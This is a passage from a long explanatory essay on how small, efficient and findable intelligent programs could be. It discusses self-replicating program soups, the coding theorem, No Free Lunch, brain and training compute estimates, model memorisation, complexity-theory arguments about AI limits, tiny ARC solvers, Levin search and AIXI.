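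Universality can therefore be common in a space of very simple machines. But rule 110 does nothing intelligent by itself, because its starting row has to contain the program. Yampolskiy considers treating universal machines as a type of mind, which would put minds almost everywhere. A stricter definition would require the machine to solve problems without being given a program that already contains the solution.

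In *Computable Model Discovery and High-Level-Programming Approximations to Algorithmic Complexity* (2021), Lemus, Acuña and colleagues studied programs in IMP, a small textbook language. IMP has 123,089,621 programs of up to nine units, where a unit is roughly one symbol or command. The researchers ran randomly chosen programs for up to 10,000 steps each until they had about 13.8 million that stopped. All of these stopped within nine steps, and almost a third had no output. The longest output was 19 bits. Most of these programs were too short to do anything interesting, so the sample is weak evidence about longer ones.

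### Programs that copy themselves

Drawing programs at random has produced some that copy themselves, but nobody has found an intelligent program this way. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts that John Koza noticed self-replicating Lisp programs in a random search. More recent experiments have measured how often such programs appear.

Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, filled a "soup" with 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each. They used a ten-instruction language in which programs can rewrite themselves as they run. Each round paired the programs at random, joined each pair into one program, ran it for a limited number of steps, and split it back into two. Nothing in the system rewarded copying, but self-replicators took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs.

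Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that interactions between programs had created most of the self-replicators. Only 3 in 1,000 runs had a takeover within the first 128 rounds, and takeovers also happened without random mutation. When the researchers planted a working self-replicator in the soup, it took over within 128 rounds in 22% of runs.

Some of the same researchers later built a detector that tests individual programs, so they no longer had to wait for a takeover (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026, in *BFF*). The detector has a program copy itself repeatedly onto random bytes and checks that most of the program's bytes survive. In a closely related language, the soup produced an average of about 5 million programs before the first self-replicator appeared. The researchers then drew programs at random, without letting them interact, and varied the probability of each byte.

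| How the random bytes were weighted | Programs per self-replicator |
|---|---|
| All 256 byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| As often as the soup writes them shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Half instructions, half bytes that do nothing | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can point the copying instruction at the start of the neighbouring program. With equal weights, the chance that a randomly drawn program is a self-replicator is about the same as that of guessing 25 coin tosses in a row. With the best weighting, it is closer to the chance of guessing 17. Changing the weighting, while keeping the same language and test, therefore raises the share of self-replicators by a factor of about 300. With a suitable weighting, random drawing also found self-replicators much faster than the soup did. Knierim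 and colleagues conclude that self-replicators need interaction to spread, but that interaction is not an especially powerful way to find them.

There are 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, strings of 64 bytes. One in 29 million of them is a self-replicator, a tiny share that still amounts to more than 10¹⁴⁶ strings.

The choice of programming language mattered even more. In a version of Forth, a single byte is enough to copy itself, and self-replicators took over almost every soup within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, the shortest self-replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes long. They designed a variant in which 25 bytes were enough, but no self-replicator arose by chance in either version. If all 25 bytes had to be exactly right, a random 25-byte string would have about a 1 in 10⁶⁰ chance of being a self-replicator.

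Copying is a much simpler task than anything people would call intelligent. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) added arithmetic problems to a soup of 524,288 random 32-byte programs written in the machine code of the Z80 processor. Programs that evaluated a given polynomial correctly got more chances to interact, but they still had to copy themselves to spread. The first successful self-replicators needed all 32 bytes for copying, so the number of problems solved fell as these programs spread. It recovered when a type that needed only a few bytes to copy itself took over.

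Programs eventually emerged that could both copy themselves and solve problems. But populations working on a single hard polynomial in isolation consistently failed, even with rewards for partial progress. Populations solved the hard problems only when they exchanged programs with others working on easier ones. The share of random programs that can solve a hard problem is therefore a poor guide to whether selection will find such a program, because that depends on the intermediate steps.

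### The bias towards simple outputs

The output of random programs is very different from random data. Zenil gives the example of the first 2,400 digits of π. Someone typing digits at random would have a 1 in 10²⁴⁰⁰ chance of producing them. If a 1,000-bit program can compute them, random coin tosses would have about a 1 in 10³⁰¹ chance of producing that program, which is still negligible but far higher.

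This is an instance of the coding theorem, which Leonid Levin proved in 1974. If K is the length of the shortest program for an output, the chance P that a random program produces the output satisfies 2⁻ᴷ ≤ P ≤ 2⁻ᴷ⁺ᶜ, where c is a constant that depends on the language. The lower limit is the chance of drawing the shortest program. The upper limit, which is harder to prove, means that longer programs with the same output raise this chance by at most a constant factor.

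Dingle and colleagues showed that a weaker version holds for many processes that are not universal machines. They estimated complexity by how much a standard method could compress each output. One example was RNA, a chain molecule whose sequence determines the shape it folds into. There are about 10³³ sequences of 55 letters but only about 10¹³ shapes, and half of all sequences fold into fewer than 0.1% of the shapes. The most common shapes are simple. The researchers found the same pattern in models of the body's daily rhythm, plant growth and financial trading. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* lists further examples, including proteins and neural networks.

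The bias towards simple outputs disappears when the process is complicated. Dingle and colleagues tested a process that multiplied 32 input bits by a table of 1,024 random entries, each +1 or −1, and recorded only the signs of the 32 results. Some outputs were far more common than others, but the common ones were no simpler than the rest. When the table followed a simple pattern, the bias returned. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) explains that an arbitrarily complex process could make any output likely. For example, a language with a special instruction for one long program makes that program likely.

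A simple output is more likely than any particular complex one, but there are so many complex outputs that together they may still be more likely. Whether this bias towards simple outputs makes intelligent programs more or less common depends on how short a program for intelligent behaviour can be.

The bias can be strong in neural networks. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied networks that answer yes or no to each of the 128 strings of seven bits. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible sets of answers, and nearly all of them are complex. But when the researchers drew 100 million random settings of a network's parameters, simple sets came up far more often than they would if every set were equally likely. The bias almost exactly offset the greater number of complex sets, so the network produced simple and complex ones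 about equally often.

The researchers could weaken the bias by drawing the parameters from a wider range. The simplest sets of answers were then still about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average set, but there were so many complex sets that most draws produced one.

They then trained both networks on the correct answers to 64 of the strings and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ sets of answers fit the training data perfectly. A learner that picked one of these at random, with equal probability, did no better than chance on the test. The strongly biased network did much better than the weakly biased one when the correct answers followed a simple pattern, but both did badly when the pattern was very complex.

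### The No Free Lunch theorems

Whether a program counts as intelligent also depends on how much weight each problem gets. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that all learning methods are equally good on average if every possible problem gets the same weight. Suppose a learner has seen the answers for 64 of the 128 strings in the example. For any string it hasn't seen, the correct answer is "yes" in exactly half of the remaining possibilities. Any prediction is therefore right half the time, whether it comes from a careful method or a coin toss.

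Wolpert's result is one of several known as No Free Lunch theorems. Another shows that every learner does badly on some problem that a different learner handles perfectly. People often cite these theorems to argue that each kind of problem needs its own specialised method. Taken literally, with every problem weighted equally, Wolpert's theorem would mean that no program learns better than any other, so it would make no sense to ask how common intelligent learners are.

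Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that real problems look nothing like problems drawn at random from all possible ones, which would almost always be nearly incompressible. They trained neural networks on real datasets and used the networks to compress the correct answers. For most of the datasets, this saved too much space for the answers to be plausibly random.

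They also tested whether different subjects share the same kind of structure. Convolutional networks, designed to recognise images, learned to make useful predictions from tables of data with no spatial layout. The language model GPT-3 strongly preferred number sequences with simple rules, and even language models with random parameters showed some preference for them. One general method can therefore do well on many real problems if it can represent complicated patterns but favours simple ones.

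This evidence counters the claim that a general learner is impossible, but it doesn't show that the universal prior is the right weighting for real problems. People tend to collect data when they hope to find a pattern, so the datasets researchers test may be more predictable than the world as a whole. A learner may also fail to find a pattern that has a short description. For example, a short program can generate the digits of π, but standard compression methods find no pattern in them.

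## How small and cheap could an intelligent program be?

Nobody knows the length of the shortest intelligent program, which would set a lower limit on how common such programs are. A practical program also has to run quickly enough, as well as be small enough to store. Proving that an intelligent program exists is much easier than working out how much storage and computing time one must use.

### A table of every reply

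Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, uses an imaginary table to show that a program able to converse like a person exists. People usually judge one another to be conscious after a brief exchange, so he assumes, generously, that no test by conversation needs more than 10²⁰ bits. The table lists every possible conversation history up to that length, along with the reply a particular person would give to each. A program that looked up its replies in this table would pass any conversation test that the person could pass. The table is finite, so the program is somewhere in program space, and Turing's halting theorem doesn't rule it out.

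No such table would fit in the observable universe, which contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. With an alphabet of 128 characters, there are more strings of 39 characters than that. Leaving out the gibberish would not make the table small enough. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that each character of printed English carries about one bit of information, because readers can guess so much from what came before. On that estimate, there are still more sensible texts of 300 characters, or about 50 words, than there are atoms.

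Solomonoff's method of prediction is at the other extreme. It applies the universal prior to every program that could have produced the data seen so far. Its definition fits in a few lines, but no computer can carry out the method exactly, and even rough versions need an enormous amount of computation.

John Searle argued that a program could pass a conversation test without understanding anything. Aaronson recounts that many critics replied that Searle invites people to picture a program as simple as the table. A program compact enough to run would have no room for a list of replies, so it would need some way to represent concepts, learn and reason. Aaronson declines to say whether compactness could make a program conscious. The critics' point about behaviour is easier to accept, since a program so much smaller than the table has to work out its replies from something more general.

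Aaronson finds no compelling evidence that every program able to pass the Turing test is nearly as inefficient as the lookup table, though someone who thinks computers can never match people could still claim this. He also sees little hope of proving it with present mathematics, even if it were true. The best evidence against it is the human brain, which passes such tests on about 20 watts.

### What fits in a genome

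The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, so it takes 2 bits to store, for a total of 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. This is an upper limit, since much of the genome is repetitive and would compress well.

The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so recording where every synapse leads would take about 460 terabytes, some 600,000 times the size of the genome. The genome can therefore contain only rules for growing a brain and for changing its connections with experience. A program that simulates a brain could also be much shorter if it grew the brain from rules. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, mentions a simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that did something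 similar. Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the synapses' strengths, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

One objection is that a genome does nothing by itself. A fertilised egg already contains the machinery that reads the DNA, and the laws of chemistry determine how the proteins fold, while a computer would need extra code to imitate both. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the genome is written in the cell's language, so the length of a translator must be added. Nobody has written that translator, so 775 megabytes is not a proven limit for a program on an ordinary computer. But much the same machinery builds a mouse or a worm, so it probably contains little that is specific to human intelligence. A program meant only to be intelligent could also omit the instructions for building organs such as the liver.

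Others object that the genome contains knowledge built up over hundreds of millions of years of evolution. That history matters a great deal for how hard the program was to find, but less for its length, because all of that knowledge had to fit into the genome or the egg around it.

Culture is a more serious complication. A newborn cannot read, do algebra or hold a conversation, and most of what an adult knows came from other people. The genome is therefore evidence about the size of a learner, which needs years of experience to become an intelligent adult. In AI, it should be compared with the code that trains a system, before the system has seen any data. That code can already be very short. Karpathy's nanoGPT, which trains a small language model, has about 600 lines. We may still lack programs that learn as well as a child does, and nobody knows whether they would need to be longer.

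### The brain's computation

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for his report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He asked how many FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. The method he trusts most estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms. Between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals pass through synapses each second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to model the effect of each, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

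Carlsmith also considers scaling up from parts of the brain that artificial systems can roughly imitate, such as the visual cortex, but gives this less weight because it is unclear how good the imitations are. Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, gives a rough ceiling. At body temperature, 20 watts is enough for at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second, or about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second if each FLOP takes ten erasures. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is necessary at under 10%.

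Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the reduced precision typical of AI. If Carlsmith's central figure is right, one H100 could match the brain in operations per second, although it might have too little memory or move data too slowly to do what the brain does.

Learning takes much longer than answering a question. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a person of about 32, who has lived for 10⁹ seconds, has used about 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that xAI used about 500 times as much, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, to train its Grok 4 model in 2025. This is one of the largest published estimates for any system. The ratio depends heavily on which figure in Carlsmith's range is used for the brain.

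| Brain, FLOP per second | Total over 10⁹ seconds | Compared with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 50,000 times less |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500 times less |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5 times less |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 2,000 times more |

On the central estimate, a learning method exists that produces a capable adult with a five-hundredth of the computation of a large training run. This comparison is only suggestive, because the adult and the trained network have different abilities. Grok 4 can discuss far more subjects than any one person, but is worse at many things that people find easy. The brain also began with whatever evolution had built in, while the network began with random weights. On the other hand, Carlsmith's figures are estimates of how much computation would be enough to do what a brain does. A program with the same abilities need not work like a brain, so the true minimum could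 be much lower than any row of the table.

### Words heard and words read

Language models also need far more text than children do. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child has met fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 8 billion parameters (the numerical weights that training adjusts) trained on 15 trillion tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and 15 trillion tokens of English make about 11 trillion words, over 100,000 times as many as the child has met.

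Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, considers this comparison misleading because children also see. He estimates that the optic nerves deliver about 10¹⁴ bytes to the brain in a child's first four years. Fifteen trillion tokens of text come to about 6 × 10¹³ bytes, so by his count a four-year-old has received more data than the model. But children born blind learn to speak and reason without any visual data, so its volume seems unlikely to explain the difference.

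Inherited knowledge probably explains some of the difference in how much data people and models need. The genome is about 77,000 times smaller than a model's training text, so it can't store anything like a library, but a compact and correct assumption about the world can save a learner an enormous number of examples. Some of the difference also arises because developers train models on law, chemistry and dozens of languages, and a child who had to learn all that would need more than 100 million words. Even so, people learn to converse, follow arguments and pick up new skills from an amount of text that would leave today's language models poor at all three. This is perhaps the clearest sign that a much better learning method is possible, since it doesn't depend on an estimate of the brain's FLOP.

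### Why nobody can prove that intelligence is expensive

Mathematicians can prove that most tasks require an enormous amount of computation. In 1949 Shannon considered circuits made of gates, each of which combines two bits into one. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) functions that assign yes or no to every string. A description of a circuit specifies, for each gate, which of 16 operations it performs and where its two inputs come from.

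Describing a circuit with 100 input bits and 6 × 10²⁷ gates takes about 190 bits per gate, or 1.1 × 10³⁰ bits. Telling all the functions of 100 bits apart takes 2¹⁰⁰ bits, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. There are therefore far fewer circuits of that size than functions, so almost every function needs a larger circuit. By comparison, a large modern processor has around 10¹¹ transistors. Almost all functions of n bits need about 2ⁿ/n gates, which is not much better than storing the complete table of answers.

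The argument does not give an example of a function that needs this many gates. Researchers have looked for one among explicit functions, which are roughly those whose answers a program can compute or check in a reasonable time. The best lower bound for an explicit function, proved in 2022, is about 3.1n gates. For 100 input bits that is about 310 gates, while almost all functions need more than 6 × 10²⁷.

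Nearly all the functions Shannon counted are patternless, so applying his result directly to intelligence would repeat the mistake of treating a special case as a random draw. A proof that intelligence requires a lot of computation would have to use some property specific to intelligent behaviour. Mathematicians can't yet give that kind of proof even for precisely defined puzzles. Most of them believe that some puzzles have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP, but Aaronson points out that they have identified huge obstacles to proving it.

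Guesses about how few steps a computation needs have often been wrong too. In 1960 the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that multiplying two n-digit numbers always takes about n² steps, as the method taught in schools does. Within a week Anatoly Karatsuba, a student at his seminar, found a method that takes about n^1.58 steps, which people had missed in thousands of years of multiplying.

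### Tasks with no fastest program

Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some tasks have no fastest program. For any computable degree of speedup, such as cutting T steps to the logarithm of T, he showed how to construct a task for which every program can be sped up by that much on all but finitely many inputs. The faster program can then be sped up in the same way, and so on forever.

Blum's tasks are highly artificial. Blum chose the answers so that one fast program after another gives a wrong answer, and working out an answer includes checking which programs have not yet been made to fail. A program can save time by storing the results of the early checks in a table. Each faster program stores a bigger table than the last, and no general procedure can find these programs.

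Nobody has shown that any task people care about behaves like this. The theorem also allows finitely many exceptions, which can include every input small enough for a real computer to read. For AI, the theorem mainly implies that a task may have no "optimal algorithm" unless one first fixes the size of the problems and of the program.

### Storing facts

Some facts, such as the year a particular museum opened, can't be generated by a short rule the way an infinite table of sums can. Li (2026) points out in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that general knowledge might narrow such a date to about 500 possible years. Choosing among them still takes about 9 bits, which a program has to store if it is to answer without looking anything up.

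Two groups have measured how much language models can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on artificial sets of facts and found a capacity of 2 bits per parameter. By their estimate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Morris and colleagues used random strings of bits, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model can only memorise them. They trained hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters, and found that as they added data, the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra precision did not add capacity.

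At these rates, a network would need between 1.7 and 3.1 billion parameters to memorise the human genome's 6.2 billion bits. Many language models that run on a laptop are larger.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text. The models memorised it until they had nearly reached their capacity, then began to learn general patterns, which take less room than the separate sentences. Knowledge and skill therefore differ in how large a model they require, and Li tried to separate them with 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity. Earlier work had suggested that the number of parameters needed for a given score on standard tests halves about every three and a half months. If facts compressed in the same way, newer models should answer more of the questions correctly than older ones of equal size. Li found no significant trend of this kind across 100 models with published weights.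 A model's number of parameters predicted its score well, and its release date added almost nothing to the prediction.

Li's method may exaggerate the importance of size. He dropped any question that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong, which favours questions that larger models do better on. The lack of progress over time is harder to attribute to his method, though it may partly reflect what developers chose to optimise. The result applies only to programs that must answer from memory. A small program with access to a library could look up the museum's opening date.

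### Why a powerful predictor cannot be simple

Skill also requires a program of some minimum length, in one precise sense. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that no short program can learn to predict every reasonably simple sequence of bits, even with unlimited time and data.

The proof resembles Turing's. For any predictor, we can write a program that repeatedly runs it to predict the next bit and then outputs the opposite. The predictor is wrong about every bit of the resulting sequence. The program consists of the predictor plus a little extra code, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. So a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least n minus a constant. Legg also showed that a predictor only slightly longer than n bits is enough.

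The word "every" is crucial because simple predictors can learn some extremely complex sequences. For example, a predictor that looks for repetition can learn any block of bits that repeats forever, even if the block is a billion random bits long. Legg's proof relies on sequences constructed to defeat a particular predictor, which nature seldom produces, although opponents in a game might. The theorem rules out a tiny program that can learn everything, but it allows one that can learn most of what people need to learn, which is all that the conjecture of a simple core of intelligence requires. The theorem also applies only to the complexity of the predictor's original code, and a short program can become enormously more complex as it absorbs data.

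### Does computational complexity limit AI?

Some writers think that complexity theory, the study of how the computing resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, does set a practical limit on AI. The technologist Ramez Naam argues that interesting problems get much harder as they get bigger, so extra intelligence helps less and less. In his example, the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of the mind's intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design only an AI 70% as intelligent as itself.

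In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen breaks the argument into a chain of premises and disputes nearly all of them. The premises are that most tasks facing an intelligent agent are in the hardest classes, that nobody can solve more than small cases of such tasks, that the best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger cases than the rest, and that slightly larger cases bring slightly larger rewards with small long-term effects.

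His strongest objection is to the first. The theorems and conjectures about hard problems usually concern exact solutions in the worst case, and most real users need neither. A standard example of a hard problem is the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Branwen notes that people have solved it exactly for 85,900 cities and found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that is within 0.05% of the shortest. The design example has a simpler flaw, since an AI could always "design" its equal by copying itself.

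The later steps in the argument fail for different reasons. Two agents can face the same growth in difficulty and still differ enormously in speed, because complexity theory ignores constant factors. Small advantages can also have large effects. A chess program with an expected score of 94% against the world champion has much more than a 94% chance of winning a match of several games, and a slightly better investor can become much richer over time.

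Some of Branwen's replies are weaker. He suggests that an AI could overcome steep computing requirements by acquiring thousands or millions of times more computing power, but how much this helps depends on how fast the requirements grow. If the work grows with the square of the problem's size, a million times more computing power allows a problem a thousand times larger. If the work doubles with each additional unit of size, it allows only about 20 more units. Approximation doesn't always help, because an almost correct encryption key won't decrypt a message, and a small error in a long weather forecast soon becomes a large one. Branwen answers that spies who can't break a code steal the key. That works for many codes, but it doesn't help with forecasting the weather.

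Branwen also cites the human takeover of the planet as evidence that returns to brainpower can be huge even when each extra neuron adds little. Humans have about 86 billion neurons, and cats 760 million. But people with the same brains lived as scattered hunters for most of the history of the species, so the takeover was partly due to accumulated knowledge. Although he has shown that Naam's argument fails, diminishing returns could still slow AI down for reasons unrelated to complexity classes. Branwen concludes that setting a limit requires a much more detailed analysis of how computation affects performance on actual tasks, and how that performance affects results in the world.

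### Very small puzzle solvers

In 2025, researchers built very small programs for ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019 to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with 7 million parameters. It scored 45% on the first version of ARC-AGI and 8% on the harder second version. Those scores were higher than those of several well-known language models of the time, including DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the network had less than 0.01% of their parameters. The paper won first place among the paper awards in the 2025 ARC Prize competition, according to the competition's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025*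 (2026).

The network repeatedly corrects its own answer. It holds the question, its current answer and a set of working notes. It updates the notes six times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this many times. The network has only two layers, but each round of improvement sends the data through the equivalent of 42 layers, and there can be 16 rounds. Running a short program for a long time is one way to trade length for computation.

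A version with 5 million parameters solved 87.4% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles after training on only 1,000 examples. An earlier, more complicated design with 27 million parameters solved 55%. Doubling the number of layers to four, with fewer repetitions, lowered the score to 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau used small networks partly because larger ones tend to memorise when examples are scarce.

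CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is smaller still, with 76,000 parameters. It is not trained in advance. For each new puzzle, it starts from random weights and searches for the most compact description of that puzzle alone, on the principle that the description that best compresses the examples will also give the missing grid. It solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on a gaming graphics card.

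Each system can solve only the kind of puzzle its designers prepared it for, Sudoku for one and ARC for the other, and neither can read a puzzle's instructions. The number of parameters also leaves out what the designers put into the code. Liao and Gu built CompressARC to treat colours as interchangeable and to handle rotated and reflected grids alike, so it doesn't have to discover these regularities. Large general models have since overtaken both systems and passed 95% on the first version of the ARC test. But the small systems show that many of these puzzles can be solved without hundreds of billions of parameters, although the performance of language models before 2025 had made that scale seem necessary.

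### Estimates of the remaining distance

A few researchers have tried to estimate how much more efficient AI software could become. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note that the organisation itself labels as rough, puts the remaining improvement at about 12 orders of magnitude. Software could then eventually do with one unit of computation what now takes a trillion.

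The estimate has two parts. For the first, Forethought assumes that a human lifetime of learning uses 10²⁴ FLOP and that training a model called GPT-6 would use 10²⁹. If the two are equally capable, human learning is five orders of magnitude more efficient. The second part, from a paper by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, is how much more efficient than the brain learning could become. People spend little of their lives in focused study, much of what they see and hear teaches them nothing, and brains have to be built from living cells. Davidson and Houlden estimate that removing such handicaps would gain 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. Adding the two parts gives 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with 12 in the middle.

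The first part depends on a guess of 10²⁹ FLOP for a model that did not yet exist, which is 200 times the estimate for Grok 4. If we start from Grok 4 instead, still assuming that the model equals a person, the gap is less than three orders of magnitude and the total range is roughly 7 to 13. Uncertainty about the brain could move this by several orders of magnitude in either direction.

The second part has even less support. In an online discussion of Davidson and Houlden's paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one of them explained that they had interviewed people about possible improvements, asked them to guess the size of the gains, and had others review the results. He called the estimates of the limits "especially speculative" and agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the paper's simulations allowed for. Neither physics nor complexity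 theory supplies a limit here, and complexity theorists can't yet prove that anything resembling intelligence requires much computation.

A program 4 orders of magnitude more efficient than the brain would learn what an adult knows with 10²⁰ FLOP, which would take one H100 chip a little over a day at full speed. OpenAI used more than ten times as much computation to train GPT-2 in 2019, and GPT-2 struggled to stay on topic for more than a few paragraphs. A program 10 orders of magnitude more efficient would need only 10¹⁴ FLOP, or a tenth of a second on the same chip. That is too little to train even a million-parameter network on the 100 million words that a child hears, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each token.

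## Is the space too large to search?

A small, efficient and intelligent program is useful only if someone can find it. Husfeldt argued in 2015 that people might never find a superintelligent one. His calculation that blind search could not find even "Hello, world!" is hard to dispute, but his claim that nobody knows a better search method that would find a superintelligent program is less convincing now than it was then.

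### Husfeldt and Häggström

Husfeldt accepts that programs can be found without blind search. Mutation and selection produced the human brain, so some path through the space of programs leads from very simple nervous systems to Einstein's. But he thinks we don't know how to recognise this path or follow it efficiently. The AI researchers of the 1960s, who wrote programs that reasoned with symbols, may have believed they were on it. If they were, the field has since left it. He considered machine learning an unlikely route because it relies on statistics and doesn't try to model thinking. Engineers could instead evolve intelligence in a simulated world that rewards it, but he notes that they would have to simulate the whole environment as well as the brains in it.

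He doubts that cleverer methods would help because of P ≠ NP and similar conjectures in the study of algorithms. He compares the fear of superintelligence to treating the exploration of the Moon, and soon of Mars, as a reason to worry about an imminent meeting with aliens.

In his reply, *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing*, Häggström accepts the arithmetic. He argues that if the library had no structure, no method could improve on blind search, but then nobody could write useful programs either. He recalls that William Dembski, a proponent of intelligent design, relied on the same assumption to argue that Darwinian evolution is impossible. Husfeldt doesn't make that assumption, so he and Häggström disagree only about how much the structure can help a searcher. Häggström also believes that P ≠ NP, but points out that people do many wonderful things without solving NP-hard problems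 efficiently. Human searchers can also make what he calls "macro-moves", such as replacing half a program in an afternoon, whereas a mutation usually changes a few letters of DNA.

This reply refutes the claim that the size of the library makes the search hopeless. The search could still fail, because the library might have enough structure for people to find word processors but not enough for them to find superintelligence. Häggström says his own forecast, a good chance of superintelligence before 2100, is based on intuition.

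They also disagreed about simulating a brain. Bostrom had written that once researchers can automatically emulate small pieces of brain tissue, only scaling remains, and Husfeldt answered that scaling is the whole problem. Häggström replied that copying a brain involves no search, so the work should grow roughly in proportion to the brain's size. A commenter under Häggström's post, evidently Husfeldt, denied that he had meant exponential growth. He made a rough estimate in which the work grows with the square of the number of neurons, and arrived at 100 billion ordinary computers, or about 10²⁰ operations a second. Another commenter objected that each neuron has only about 1,000 connections, so the square is far too high. Since 2024, companies have had data centres with 100,000 H100 chips, which at full speed can reach even the higher figure, but nobody has the map of a human brain that a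 simulation would need.

Husfeldt's judgement of machine learning looks worse each year. His examples of the state of the art in the early 2010s were Watson and Apple's Siri. In 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and by 2026 AI systems were helping to settle Busy Beaver machines that human contributors had been unable to settle. All of these systems came from machine learning. Husfeldt could still answer that none of them is superintelligent and that machine learning may never produce one that is. But machine learning has achieved much more than symbolic reasoning did.

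### The best possible blind search

A blind search that runs each program to the end will get stuck on one that never stops, and by Turing's theorem no method can always identify such programs in advance. In 1973 Leonid Levin published a search that avoids getting stuck and works for any problem whose solutions are easy to check, such as factoring a large number.

1. Start with a small budget of computing steps.
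2. Divide the budget among all programs, giving each program of *l* bits a share of 2⁻ˡ. Programs whose share is less than one step have to wait.
3. Run each program for its share and check any answer it gives.
4. If no answer is correct, double the budget and start again.

The shares are the weights of the universal prior, so they never add up to more than the whole budget. A program that runs forever uses only its own share. If some program of *l* bits solves the problem in *t* steps, the search finds the solution once the budget reaches 2ˡ × *t* steps. Because of the earlier rounds and the doubling, the whole search takes at most about four times that many steps.

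Because the factor 2ˡ doesn't depend on the size of the problem, Levin search is as fast as the best program for the task, apart from a constant factor and the time spent checking answers. If P = NP, contrary to what most mathematicians believe, anyone could write down a fast method for all such puzzles today without knowing how the best one works.

The constant makes the search impractically slow. The table assumes a computer that performs 10²⁰ steps a second and a program that needs only a million steps to produce its answer. It leaves out the factor of up to four.

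| Program length in bits | Total steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | a hundredth of a second |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 3 hours |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10³⁰ | 380 years |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁶ | 400 million years |
| 120 | 1.3 × 10⁴² | 420 trillion years |

A hundred bits is only about 14 characters, and a million steps is also very little for an intelligent program. Suppose a learner needs 10²⁴ steps of experience before anyone can tell whether it is any good, which is the central estimate for the number of steps a human brain performs in about 32 years. The computer could run this program in less than three hours, but finding it by Levin search would take about 340,000 years even if it were only 30 bits long. A language in which the right program was shorter would not help, because whoever designed the language would already have done most of the searching.

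One commenter on Häggström's post, writing as a mathematician, suggests that mathematical reasoning has a short core from which a searcher could reach the rest of the library. The commenter's reason is that everyone can, in principle, follow every proof anyone has found. But following a proof is much easier than finding one. A short program that lists all proofs will eventually reach every provable theorem, but it is useless for the same reason as Levin search.

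### A time-bounded ideal agent

Levin search requires a quick test of each answer, but someone deciding what to do next seldom has one. Around 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined an ideal agent, AIXI, that doesn't need such a test. AIXI predicts the results of its actions by Solomonoff's method, which no computer can carry out exactly, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

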